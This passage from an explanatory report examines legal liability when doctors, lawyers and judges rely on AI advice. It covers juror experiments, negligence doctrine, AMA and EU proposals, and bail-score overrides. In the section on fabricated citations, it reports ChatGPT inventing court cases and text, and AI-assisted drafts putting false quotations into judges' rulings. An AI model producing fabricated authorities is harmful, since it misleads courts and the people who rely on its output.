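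Tacconelli and colleagues describe the US results as a replication. The pattern was the same, but the effects were smaller in 2023, when following the AI was worth only 0.42 points and giving the standard dose 0.29. Attitudes may have changed since 2020, or the two samples may have differed in some other respect. In either case, a lawyer advising a hospital today should expect a much weaker effect than the 2020 figures suggest.

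Tacconelli and colleagues also think "follow both" best describes the German physicians, but the evidence is weak. The physicians gave significantly higher ratings to doctors who accepted the AI's advice. Whether the doctor had given the standard dose made no statistically significant difference, so a simpler rule, "follow the AI", fits the results about as well. The sample was also smaller than planned and came from four university hospitals, whose staff may judge cases differently from experienced court experts. German lay people gave somewhat more weight to standard care than to the AI.

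### Mock jurors and the missed bleed

Tobia and colleagues conclude that doctors can reduce their risk of liability by accepting standard advice from an AI system. Their experiment does not quite show this, because every scenario included an AI system. Participants judged the doctor who accepted its advice more favorably than the doctor who rejected it, but they might have judged a doctor without AI at least as favorably as either.

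An experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 included that comparison. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 people stories about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest, and asked whether they sided with the patient suing her. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the results for the bleed:

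| What the participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | about 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

When the radiologist missed a finding, having overridden an AI system's flag clearly hurt her case, but an AI system that missed it too did not clearly help her. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that participants were as likely to side with her when no AI was involved as when the AI had agreed with her.

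Part of this penalty is reasonable, because a flag is evidence of a bleed and a careful radiologist should have looked again. But the participants knew that the flag was right, and the radiologist did not. Bernstein suspects that many people think of AI as a kind of magic, so the participants may also have assumed that such flags are nearly always right.

The researchers told some participants one of two error rates to see whether it would change the participants' minds. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged scans that contain no abnormality. The *false omission rate* is the share of unflagged scans that do contain one. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 scans, the system flags 1,850, of which 900 have no bleed, so its false discovery rate is 49%. It leaves 8,150 unflagged, of which 50 have a bleed, so its false omission rate is 0.6%.

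When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants its false omission rate reduced the share who sided with the patient against the radiologist from half to a third. Telling them the false discovery rate also made them more lenient towards a radiologist who had overridden a correct flag. Bernstein thinks people sympathise more with radiologists once they learn that AI makes mistakes. A low false omission rate could also have helped the radiologist by showing that there were good grounds to be reassured when the system raised no flag.

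But even an accurate error rate can mislead a jury. The false discovery rate covers all flags, including those the radiologist agreed with. In the invented example, 49% of all flags are false, but 90% of the 950 flags on scans she reads as normal are false. A juror who hears only the 49% might think that a flag she rejected was about as likely to be right as wrong. Her lawyer would want to cite the 90%, and the patient's lawyer could fairly reply that a 10% chance of a bleed was still too high to ignore before giving t-PA.

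Bernstein and others used the same story in the 2026 experiment described earlier. About 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist did a single reading, compared with 53% when she did an extra reading before seeing the flag. The two studies asked slightly different questions, but the first figure is close to the 72.9% found in 2025, and the second is close to the 56% for a radiologist with no AI. A radiologist who forms her own view first may therefore avoid most of the added legal risk of overriding a correct flag.

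The experiment doesn't show why reading the scan twice protected the radiologist. She took more care, and she also formed her first opinion before the AI could influence it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* acknowledges that this early opinion might explain the result. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a case in which the radiologist sees the AI's flag from the start and reads the scan twice. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

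Hospitals should be careful about adopting double reading for legal reasons alone. Experts who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice sometimes stick to it too stubbornly, so double reading could still leave bleeds undetected even though it looks careful to jurors.

### From stories to verdicts

The two sets of experiments are not directly comparable, so their results can't simply be combined into one rule such as "follow the AI and you will be safe". The chemotherapy story involves a choice between treatments that might both have seemed sensible beforehand. In the radiology stories, the doctor overlooked something that was on the image. The chemotherapy studies also vary whether the treatment was standard, which has no equivalent in the radiology studies because missing a bleed is never standard care.

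The studies also asked different questions. The 2023 chemotherapy study asked participants to rate reasonableness on a seven-point scale, while the radiology study asked for something closer to a verdict. The chemotherapy doctor's average rating was above the midpoint in every version, and at least half the participants sided against the radiologist in most versions of the bleed scenario. Because the measures differ, these results cannot show that jurors are harsher on radiologists than on cancer doctors.

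The results consistently show that rejecting AI advice looks bad when the advice turns out to be right. Part of the reason is that a doctor who rejects wrong advice has usually protected her patient, who then has no reason to sue. Jurors therefore see only the overrides that went badly, not the much larger number that went well.

Both kinds of story leave out parts of a full trial. Tobia and colleagues point out that jurors would normally hear one expert defend following the AI and another criticise it, and that the effect of such testimony is unknown. Jurors also have to deliberate and decide about causation, which the chemotherapy studies told participants to assume.

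Jury deliberation could widen or narrow a difference between two stories. Suppose, for illustration, that a jury of 12 always adopts the view that at least seven members held at the start. If each juror independently has a 53% chance of favouring the patient, at least seven will favour him about 47% of the time. If each has a 75% chance, at least seven will do so about 94% of the time. The share of participants who sided with the patient in these studies is therefore not an estimate of how often a radiologist would lose. Most malpractice cases settle before trial, though lawyers on both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

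### How a judge might decide

In England no jury would hear the case, and lay opinion matters less. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on harms from AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) lists as a key point that *Bolam* still applies.

Berz argues that doctors are not obliged to follow an AI system merely because it is more accurate than most of them. A duty to follow a recommendation could arise only if using the system was lawful and suitable for the patient, and if an authoritative body had endorsed it as part of good practice. In England that body might be NICE, which issues clinical guidelines for the National Health Service. The doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the system made the recommendation. Even then, the doctor could reject it for a good reason,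 such as evidence that the developer had not tested the system on similar patients, but not because of unease alone.

The condition about endorsement is sensible because an individual doctor cannot validate a complex system. The condition about understanding is harder to defend. Berz suggests tools such as heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced the output, but these explanations can be persuasive without being accurate. In the earlier invented example, a system with 99% sensitivity and specificity flagged a scan that the radiologist had read as normal, and the chance of a bleed was still 54%. It would be strange to excuse her for ignoring a risk that high just because the flag came without an explanation.

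Berz's own account of negligence suggests a better answer. Judges consider how likely a harm is, how serious it would be, and how much trouble it would take to prevent. She illustrates this with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, though it is not part of English law. On this formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm that it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm.

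The earlier calculation for a second reading has the same form. The reading was worth having if missing a bleed was more than about 11 times as bad as the cost of the reading, and under the formula it would be negligent not to ask for one above that ratio. The patient must prove his case on the balance of probabilities, but he does not have to prove that a bleed was probable when the radiologist looked at the scan, because a small chance of very serious harm can be enough. Berz cites the English case *Marriott*, where a small risk of serious harm made it indefensible not to refer a patient for further investigation.

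She objects that such calculations can't be done when an AI system is opaque, because nobody can estimate the risk in the individual case. But a hospital that has counted its system's errors can estimate the risk for a type of case, as it does for any other test. Her objection is stronger where nobody has collected those figures or tested the system on a group the patient belongs to.

Berz gives the example of a doctor who *follows* wrong advice and stops investigating because an AI system has missed a brain tumour. By the time anyone discovers the tumour, the damage is irreversible. If NICE or a similar body has endorsed the system, relying on it is at first sight reasonable. The doctor could still be negligent if she used the system on patients for whom it was not intended, or ignored symptoms that pointed to a tumour. Berz thinks the doctor may also have a duty to investigate further when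 the consequences could be grave and the system gives no discernible reason for its conclusion. That duty would serve much of the purpose of requiring the doctor to understand the system, without giving her an excuse to ignore it.

The outcome of a lawsuit over a radiologist's decision to dismiss an AI flag may depend on the records. A judge can draw conclusions against a hospital that should have kept records and did not, because the hospital controlled the evidence. If nobody knows which version of the software was running, or whether the radiologist saw its flag, the uncertainty might not help the hospital. A note that she compared the flagged spot with an older scan would support her, provided the comparison was a good reason to dismiss the flag.

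### Defensive practice

Doctors practise defensively when they order tests or avoid treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. AI advice could encourage them to do this by rejecting unusual recommendations, even good ones, as the analysis by Price and colleagues implies, or by accepting flags they believe to be wrong, as the radiology experiments suggest.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid gland and finds what she considers a harmless cyst. An AI system flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a biopsy he does not need, and he bears most of the burden of it. If she overrides the flag, she has to reassure him and write down why she is not doing a biopsy, and she bears most of the legal risk if the system turns out to be right.

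Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that disagreeing with AI has become too risky for radiologists, and that patients suffer through extra tests, anxiety and higher bills. Many radiologists already feared lawsuits. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named this fear as a source of stress. Some hospitals also store the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a patient's lawyer can easily find a flag that the radiologist dismissed. Doctors in other specialties have similar worries. In interviews reported in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

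These worries don't show that doctors have changed what they do. Sánchez calls the prediction of extra testing plausible but untested. It would also be hard to test, because defensive practice can look the same as good care. In the invented example, a radiologist's normal reading leaves a 1.2% chance of a bleed, and a flag raises that to 10%. If every missed bleed led to a trial, and jurors decided as Bernstein's participants did, her chance of losing a case over that scan would rise from about 0.7% to 7.3%. Most of this elevenfold increase comes from the greater chance of a bleed, and jurors' harsher view of her adds only a factor of 1.3. A radiologist who asks for a second reading to protect herself therefore also protects the patient.

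If she instead reported a bleed on every such scan, she would be wrong nine times in ten, and patients who needed t-PA would go without it. Those patients might also have grounds to sue. None of the radiology experiments tested how jurors would judge a radiologist who followed an incorrect AI flag, so it is unclear whether reporting a bleed she does not see would reduce her legal risk.

Doctors' organisations prefer to solve the problem by reducing doctors' liability. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients. Whether less liability would reduce defensive practice depends as much on what doctors believe about the law as on the law itself. A doctor who has read or heard about the work of Price and colleagues may avoid nonstandard recommendations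 even if most jurors would forgive her for following one.

### The first claims and complaints

Patients have brought the first few claims against England's National Health Service that name AI as a possible factor, and NHS Resolution, the body that deals with such claims, is now handling them. Sánchez takes this from a September 2026 opinion article in the *BMJ* by Daniel Sokol. The claims may involve very different tools, and naming AI as a possible factor does not prove that it caused harm.

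In guidance last updated in September 2026, NHS Resolution says that no relevant case law has yet clarified the standard of care for AI tools. It expects disputes over whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately or failed to use her own judgement, whether she used it in line with guidance and its regulatory approval, and whether anyone ignored its known weaknesses. It also tells clinicians that they should *always* check an AI result before making a clinical decision. This is easy if checking means considering whether the result fits the patient. If it means confirming the result, a radiologist who cannot see a bleed that the AI has flagged can do so only by asking for another reading or test.

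Sokol recommends that doctors be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting AI advice beyond the fact that the system produced it, and that they record their reasons. A system's measured accuracy at the doctor's own hospital would count as such a reason, so doctors could still defer to the system.

Patients and colleagues can also complain to a professional regulator, which can restrict or end a doctor's career but does not award compensation. HSJ (2026), a British health service publication, reported that the General Medical Council received eight complaints about doctors' alleged misuse of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. The council closed six of the 2025 complaints after an initial review and investigated the other two, one of which was still open in July 2026. The regulator for nurses and midwives received four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026, and fully investigated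 one of the five. These numbers are tiny for professions of this size and count only accusations, so they are weak evidence of how often clinicians misuse AI.

### Fabricated citations in court

The record of punishment for relying on AI is much clearer for lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a document that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One did the research, and the other signed the document without reading the cases. When the court asked for copies, they supplied text that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He accepted that lawyers may use AI tools but held that they remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

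In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim against a Qatari bank in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The claimant's solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator and warned that lawyers who put false material before a court could face contempt proceedings.

Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including quotations that did not appear in the sources cited. They later told a Senate committee chairman that their staff had used the AI systems ChatGPT and Perplexity, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. The judges corrected their rulings, but nobody could have sued them for negligence, because American judges are immune from such lawsuits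 when they act as judges.

A court can penalise the lawyers without most of the proof that makes medical negligence cases difficult. It can discipline a lawyer for a false citation that harmed nobody, and it needs no expert to say what a careful lawyer would have done. Anyone can check in a database whether a case exists, usually in a few minutes, and the lawyer can do this before signing. The lawyer also chose to use the tool, or to trust someone who had, and vouched for the contents by signing. He had the time, information and authority to prevent the error, so he is not a moral crumple zone.

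The radiologist cannot look up in a database whether a flag is right, and her hospital may have chosen both the software and how long she has for each scan. Holding whoever signs responsible for every error is fair to the lawyer but would often be unfair to the radiologist. And if lawyers with so much to lose sometimes skip a check that takes minutes, the threat of a penalty will probably not be enough to make busy doctors carry out much harder checks.

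The contrast is weaker when the cited case exists but does not support the lawyer's argument. The lawyer then has to read and interpret the decision, and two careful lawyers might disagree about what it means. A court would have to decide whether the lawyer's interpretation was reasonable, which is much closer to the question a jury must answer about a radiologist's reading of a faint spot on a scan.

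## Dividing liability among experts, institutions and developers

When a radiologist using AI misses a bleed, the patient might sue her, the hospital that chose the software or the company that developed it. A principle from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi would place the cost on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the harm at the least expense, to give that party a financial reason to prevent the next injury. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that with opaque AI this is often the developer, because making a system easier to oversee costs less than having every user compensate for its opacity.

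### Three ways to prevent the same injury

The Learned Hand formula weighs the cost of a precaution against the probability and size of the harm. A hypothetical example shows what each party would have to do under this formula.

In a hypothetical case, a hundred hospitals use the same software to look for bleeds, and each scans 10,000 heads a year. The software often misses bleeds next to metal clips, which appear on 200 of each hospital's yearly scans. Because radiologists rely on the software, each hospital injures an average of one patient every five years, and each injury costs $2 million. The expected loss is $400,000 a year per hospital, or $40 million a year in total. Nobody yet knows that the clips are the problem. Any one of three precautions would prevent all these injuries.

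| Precaution | Yearly cost per hospital | Yearly cost for 100 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| A second radiologist rereads every scan | $500,000 | $50 million |
| The hospital tests the software, then has a second radiologist reread only scans with clips | $70,000 | $7 million |
| The developer retrains the software on scans with clips | $10,000, if the developer passes on the cost | $1 million |

A second reading costs $50. On a randomly chosen scan, it has a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing an injury, so it saves only $40 on average, and the radiologist is not negligent if she skips it. Once the hospital's tests have revealed the weakness, she can limit second readings to scans with clips, where the chance is 1 in 1,000 and the average saving is $2,000. Skipping the reading on those scans would be negligent. Her legal duty therefore depends on tests that only the hospital or the developer can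 run.

Here the developer can prevent the injuries most cheaply. If its customers report their injuries, it is also best placed to notice the problem, because it would learn of all 20 a year. But if only ten hospitals used the software, testing would cost them $700,000 in total, less than the developer's $1 million. If the errors came from one hospital's new scanner, that hospital could prevent them most cheaply. And if an old scan that the software never sees would reveal the bleed, the radiologist can prevent the injury by opening it. A rule that makes the same party liable for every AI error will put liability on the wrong party in some of these cases.

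The formula and the principle can also give different results. If neither the hospitals nor the developer took any precautions, both were negligent under the formula, since each had one worth taking. Calabresi's principle, however, would put the whole cost on the developer.

Htin doubts that the formula works for experts at all. He argues that if the software detects patterns no human can see, the burden of verifying its output approaches infinity. That is true of checking by eye, but a hospital can repeat the scan or order a different test at an ordinary price.

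### Whom the patient can claim from

The main legal rules differ in who pays and in what the patient has to prove.

| Rule | Who pays | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence of the expert | The expert, usually through an insurer | She was careless, and this caused the injury |
| Employer's liability for staff | The hospital | An employee was negligent while doing her job |
| The institution's own negligence | The hospital | It was careless in choosing, testing or monitoring the software, and this caused the injury |
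| Product liability | The developer | The software was defective, and the defect caused the injury |
| Strict liability for AI | Whoever the law names | The software caused the injury |
| Compensation fund | The fund, from levies or taxes | The injury is of a kind the fund covers |

According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026), most legal experts still hold clinicians responsible for the final decision when software advises them. This gives clinicians a reason to take care, but also to practise defensively, and it gives developers no direct reason to retrain the software.

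An employer's liability for its staff, known as *vicarious liability*, gives the patient a defendant who can pay and encourages the hospital to train and supervise people. It doesn't help the patient in the clip example, because the radiologist was not negligent and so the hospital has no employee's fault to answer for. Iong discusses treating the software as if it were an employee. A court would then need a standard for the software's conduct, and could ask whether a radiologist who made the same mistake would have been negligent. The patient would no longer have to prove that a person was careless.

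A claim for the hospital's own negligence covers its failure to test the software, so it encourages hospitals to test. But the patient must show what a test would have revealed, and the hospital and the developer hold the data. Some legal theorists would go further by imposing a *non-delegable duty*, under which a hospital must provide safe care and cannot hand that duty to a machine. Iong warns that putting all the liability on hospitals could deter them from using helpful systems, or lead them to spend too much on monitoring.

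Product liability gives the developer a reason to fix the software. The patient must prove that the software was defective, but usually not that the developer was careless. A wrong answer is not necessarily a defect. If software misses 1% of bleeds, as disclosed on its label, a missed bleed may be no more a defect than a known side effect of a drug. If the software keeps learning after sale, the developer can also argue that the fault arose in use. American law often lets the maker of a medical product meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, which again makes the doctor the natural defendant.

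Htin would presume that the developer was negligent after an unexplained injury, unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. This would help patients and reward developers for keeping good records. However, a general standard is unlikely to require testing on scans with metal clips, so compliance should not end the case if the developer knew about the clips or could easily have found out.

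Under strict liability for AI, the patient would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. Whoever is liable would weigh the full cost of injuries against the cost of preventing them. Htin objects that strict liability would act as a tax on innovation, and that negligence better suits systems that change after sale because it can impose a continuing duty to monitor them. The second objection is weak because a developer who must pay for every later injury has at least as much reason to monitor the system.

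A more serious problem is that a safer system could lead to more liability than the people it replaces. In an earlier example, a radiologist missed 100 of 1,000 bleeds and a better system missed ten. Many of her 100 misses would lead to no compensation, because careful radiologists also miss bleeds. A strictly liable developer would pay for all ten of the system's misses, and its only reward for the 90 injuries it prevented would be what it could charge hospitals. If the human errors went largely uncompensated, a hospital might save money by keeping the less accurate radiologist. Applying strict liability to human errors too would remove this distortion but cost much more.

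Insurance can change how the liable party behaves, though it does not decide who is liable. Htin points out that a firm will adopt a safety measure if it costs less than the resulting cut in the firm's premium. The incentive works only if insurers can observe which firms test their software and charge them less. Insurers also see claims from many institutions, so they might have noticed the 20 injuries a year that no single hospital could recognise as a pattern. A compensation fund pays patients quickly and spares them a trial over fault, but it also fails to reward prevention if every hospital contributes the same amount.

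These rules do much less for people harmed by decisions outside medicine. A detained defendant usually cannot sue the judge, and he has no way to prove that a risk score wrongly kept him in jail. Even when a company pays, an individual may be blamed. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Htin calls the driver a "liability sponge", although the company paid the compensation.

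### How contracts move the cost

The party a court orders to pay the patient may not bear the cost in the end. In an *indemnity* clause, one party promises to cover another's losses from a claim. If a hospital has indemnified the developer and the patient wins $2 million from the developer, the hospital must reimburse the developer. A contract can also cap what the hospital may recover from the developer, or state that clinicians make all final decisions.

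In the clip example, a developer facing $40 million a year in claims would spend $1 million to fix its software. If all 100 hospitals have indemnified it, the fix saves it nothing in claims, though it might still lose customers if it leaves the software unfixed. The hospitals would then have to spend $7 million on testing or persuade the developer to act.

Clauses like these need not lead to bad results. The hospitals could each offer the developer $10,000 for the fix, or accept the risk in return for a lower price. But to bargain well they need to know how often the software fails, and the developer knows more about that than they do. A small practice may have to accept standard terms. A radiologist employed by a hospital typically has no part in the negotiation.

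Hospitals can also ask developers to indemnify them. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* warns that developers may resist broad promises to cover a hospital's losses, especially where they use its data to improve models for other clients. The KevinMD opinion article *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026) criticises companies whose terms leave the clinician with all the risk of the model's mistakes. It argues that such terms were tolerable when software scheduled appointments, but not when it writes a suicide risk assessment. It says developers should make clear performance claims, define the intended use and offer "real indemnification".

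These contracts cannot ordinarily take away the patient's claim, because she has not signed them, but they may influence a court's view of what the developer undertook to do. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that, in an Alabama case over a death, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts took the same approach, a developer could protect itself by naming the physician as the decision-maker, even if the physician had little time or information. But Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, quoted in the same article, sees American courts moving towards holding companies responsible for the AI systems they design, train and deploy. One state case cannot show which approach will prevail in medicine.

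### Proposals from American doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American physicians' group, has proposed shifting more of the liability to developers and institutions. Its framework, published on October 29, 2026 (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*), gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they do not control much of its development and deployment (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

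In November the AMA adopted a policy that goes further. Bettelheim reports that it calls for federal and state laws to:

- protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended;
- make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data;
- hold hospitals, insurers and technology vendors responsible if they require the use of a particular product and it causes harmful errors.

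The AMA gives the example of a system that makes a plausible treatment recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. A physician may have no way to check what information the system used. If so, she is unlikely to be the party who can prevent the error at the lowest cost, and suing her would do little to improve the system.

The policy's general principle is close to Calabresi's. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the AMA wants to hold accountable whoever is best positioned to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. Applied consistently, this would sometimes make physicians accountable, since only they can examine the patient or recognise that a diagnosis in the record is out of date. A resolution proposed to the AMA in 2024 asked for safeguards that would assign liability to software developers. The October framework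 is easier to defend because it leaves some responsibility with each party.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the authorities that license American doctors, has placed far more responsibility on the physician. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told Law360 that the federation's principles make the physician solely liable for harm from AI tools, and said the AMA favours "shared liability" instead. Glenn Cohen, who co-wrote the 2019 analysis of physicians' liability with Price and Gerke, was surprised by the emphasis on physicians. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI badly.

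The AMA has also argued, in comments to the White House, that worries about liability make physicians hesitate to use AI. This is a weak argument for a legal shield if the aim is simply wider use, because the AMA's own survey found that over 80% of physicians now use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023 (Pennic, 2026, *AMA Survey*). Fear of lawsuits could still affect which tools physicians choose, or whether they follow unusual advice.

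### The case against a shield for physicians

In principle, negligence law already protects physicians who use AI with reasonable care. Critics can therefore argue that an additional liability shield would mostly protect careless physicians.

In the earlier case, a radiologist sees a new bright spot on a scan but reports no bleed because the software raised no flag. If the law treats this as using the software "as intended", the patient cannot recover damages from her. He may not be able to recover them from the developer either, because software that misses no more bleeds than its label states may not be defective. He would then have permanent brain damage and nobody to pay for his care, even though the radiologist was best able to prevent the injury and ignored the evidence.

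A lawmaker could avoid this result by defining intended use to include careful review of each output. But then the law would give no protection to any physician whom a jury considered careless, so it would change little. To help physicians without protecting carelessness, the law would have to specify which checks are enough, such as reading the scan and comparing it with any earlier one. It could also excuse physicians from checking what their hospital has given them no means of checking.

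The AMA's insurance requirement does not by itself ensure that injured patients are compensated, because liability insurance pays only when the insured party is liable. A law that removed patients' claims against physicians without making it easier to claim against developers or hospitals could leave more patients with nothing, even if every developer had a large policy.

The argument about incentives is weaker than the one about compensation. Most physicians have malpractice insurance and seldom pay damages themselves, and licensing boards could still discipline them if they were shielded from lawsuits. They also have professional reasons to care about their patients. But a lawsuit can damage a physician's reputation and raise her premiums, so removing the threat might make her slightly less careful when only she has the decisive information. At an AMA panel, one speaker told physicians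 that they were "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" (Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*).

Defenders of a liability shield have good grounds to argue that negligence law does not protect physicians enough. Jurors know how the case ended, and in the experiments described earlier, participants judged a radiologist much more harshly when she had rejected a correct AI flag. Even a physician who wins may spend years defending herself. These are reasons to spare physicians the lawsuit, but patients could still sue the hospital. The hospital would pay for its physicians' negligent AI-assisted decisions and could not recover the money from them, but it could claim from the developer if the software was at fault.

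This arrangement suits a physician whose hospital requires the software, and in that case the AMA's policy is persuasive. It suits a doctor in her own practice less well, because she chose the tool and has no larger institution to pay. Iong would similarly keep clinicians responsible when AI assists them, and place more liability on the organisations behind a system as it becomes more autonomous.

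Hospitals do not want to be the main payer. Bettelheim reports that they generally support making developers and vendors responsible for monitoring performance, because many systems are so opaque that flaws are hard to identify. That argument is good for a weakness shared by all 100 hospitals in the clip example, but poor for problems with a hospital's own scanner, staffing or patients, which the developer cannot see.

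AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the US Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes post-sale monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. The Hand formula supports that objection in principle, since monitoring can cost more than the harm it prevents. However, a regulator often needs some monitoring to learn how risky a product is. The agency also oversees only software that counts as a medical device, so its rules would not cover some of the AI that hospitals use.

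### New product liability rules in the EU

The EU is making claims against developers easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Products already on the market by then remain under the 1985 directive, which left the status of software in dispute.

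Under the directive, a patient must still prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But once she has presented a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proving them excessively difficult and the patient shows that they are likely. Htin's account leaves out the requirement to show likelihood, which prevents a patient from winning merely by pointing out that a neural network is hard to understand.

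In the clip example, the developer might have to disclose its test results, which would show how few scans with clips it had used. The developer could try to rebut any presumption. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict that defence. That defence would be weak here, since any competent tester could have found the problem.

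The directive also partly addresses concerns about systems that keep learning after sale. Courts must take this ability into account, and a developer remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. A contract cannot remove the developer's liability to the injured person, which makes standard disclaimers less useful, although a hospital and a developer may still argue about how to divide the cost.

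Claims against the radiologist, or against a hospital that merely uses the software, remain under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier through duties to disclose evidence and a presumption about causation. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and has since done so. According to its preamble, the proposal did not need to cover harm from a human decision when the AI system had only supplied information or advice. A patient whose radiologist followed bad advice would therefore probably have gained little from it.

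The EU's new rules therefore give developers a stronger incentive than hospitals or experts. This fits the clip example, but if an error began with one hospital's new scanner, the software might not be defective, and the patient would then have only an ordinary negligence claim.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

A trial in Utah gives the expert a less central role. Doctronic, the company running it, uses AI to help renew prescriptions and has obtained malpractice insurance, Tanner reported in late October 2026. Utah was considering shared liability at the time, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI. Anderson saw Doctronic's insurance as a possible sign that more technology companies will accept a share of liability, particularly for systems that act partly on their own.

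If software renews a prescription without a clinician judging the case, the company cannot easily argue that a clinician made the final decision. The company also controls the software, the questions put to patients and the limits on which drugs it may renew, so it can often prevent errors at the lowest cost. The insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient would receive any money the company owed, but does not determine when the company would be liable. A court might compare the software with a careful clinician renewing the same prescription, or might treat an error as a product defect, and the patient would have to prove different things in each case.

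Some physicians oppose letting AI substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. A resolution proposed within the AMA (2026) cites Doctronic and calls for model laws against this. It would also bar the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

Insurance is probably easier to price for software that does one narrow task, such as renewals, than for a system that advises on many kinds of decision. The insurer can count how many renewals the software handles and how many lead to harm. For a radiologist who reads scans with AI advice, the insurer would also have to know how often she follows the advice, how often she is right to reject it, and how much time her hospital gives her. Anderson describes a "standoff" between hospitals and leading AI developers over who will control and answer for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with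 some independence. He says the health care provider is still liable in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool.

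## Unequal effects of accepting and overriding AI scores

If an expert overrides AI scores more often for one group than for another, two people with the same score can receive different decisions, even when the score treats both groups equally. An insurer would want to know how often she overrides AI advice, but the people she decides about also need to know whose cases she overrides.

### How overrides create or remove a disparity

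Suppose a bail score puts 1,000 defendants from group A and 1,000 from group B in the same category and recommends releasing them all. In each group, 200 would miss a court date or be rearrested if released. Judges detain some of these defendants anyway, and are no better than chance at choosing the ones who would miss court or be rearrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score recommends release | 1,000 | 1,000 |
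| Judges detain anyway | 100 | 250 |
| Detained, but would have caused no problem | 80 | 200 |

The score is equally accurate for both groups, so someone who audited only the software would find nothing wrong, even though 120 more people from group B are in jail needlessly.

Overrides can also correct an unfair score. Suppose groups A and B behave alike, but the police arrest people in B more readily, so the score recommends detaining 300 people from B and only 200 from A. If judges notice this and release 100 of the 300, they detain 200 people from each group. They have again overridden the score more often for one group, but this time the result is fairer. So a difference in override rates does not by itself show that judges are unfair. It also matters whether the score is equally accurate for both groups and whether the judges override it in the right cases.

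### Judges who override bail scores

The most detailed evidence comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. A risk score recommended release in about 84% of cases. Judges detained 12% of the defendants the score recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

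Researchers can estimate how a group of detained defendants would have behaved if released, though they cannot know this for any one defendant. The court in this city assigned cases to judges almost at random, so each judge saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. How those defendants later behaved shows roughly how risky everyone below that score was, including the people whom stricter judges detained. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate how many released defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if the court had followed the score. They compared each judge with the score at the same release rate, so that judges would not look worse merely for being more lenient.

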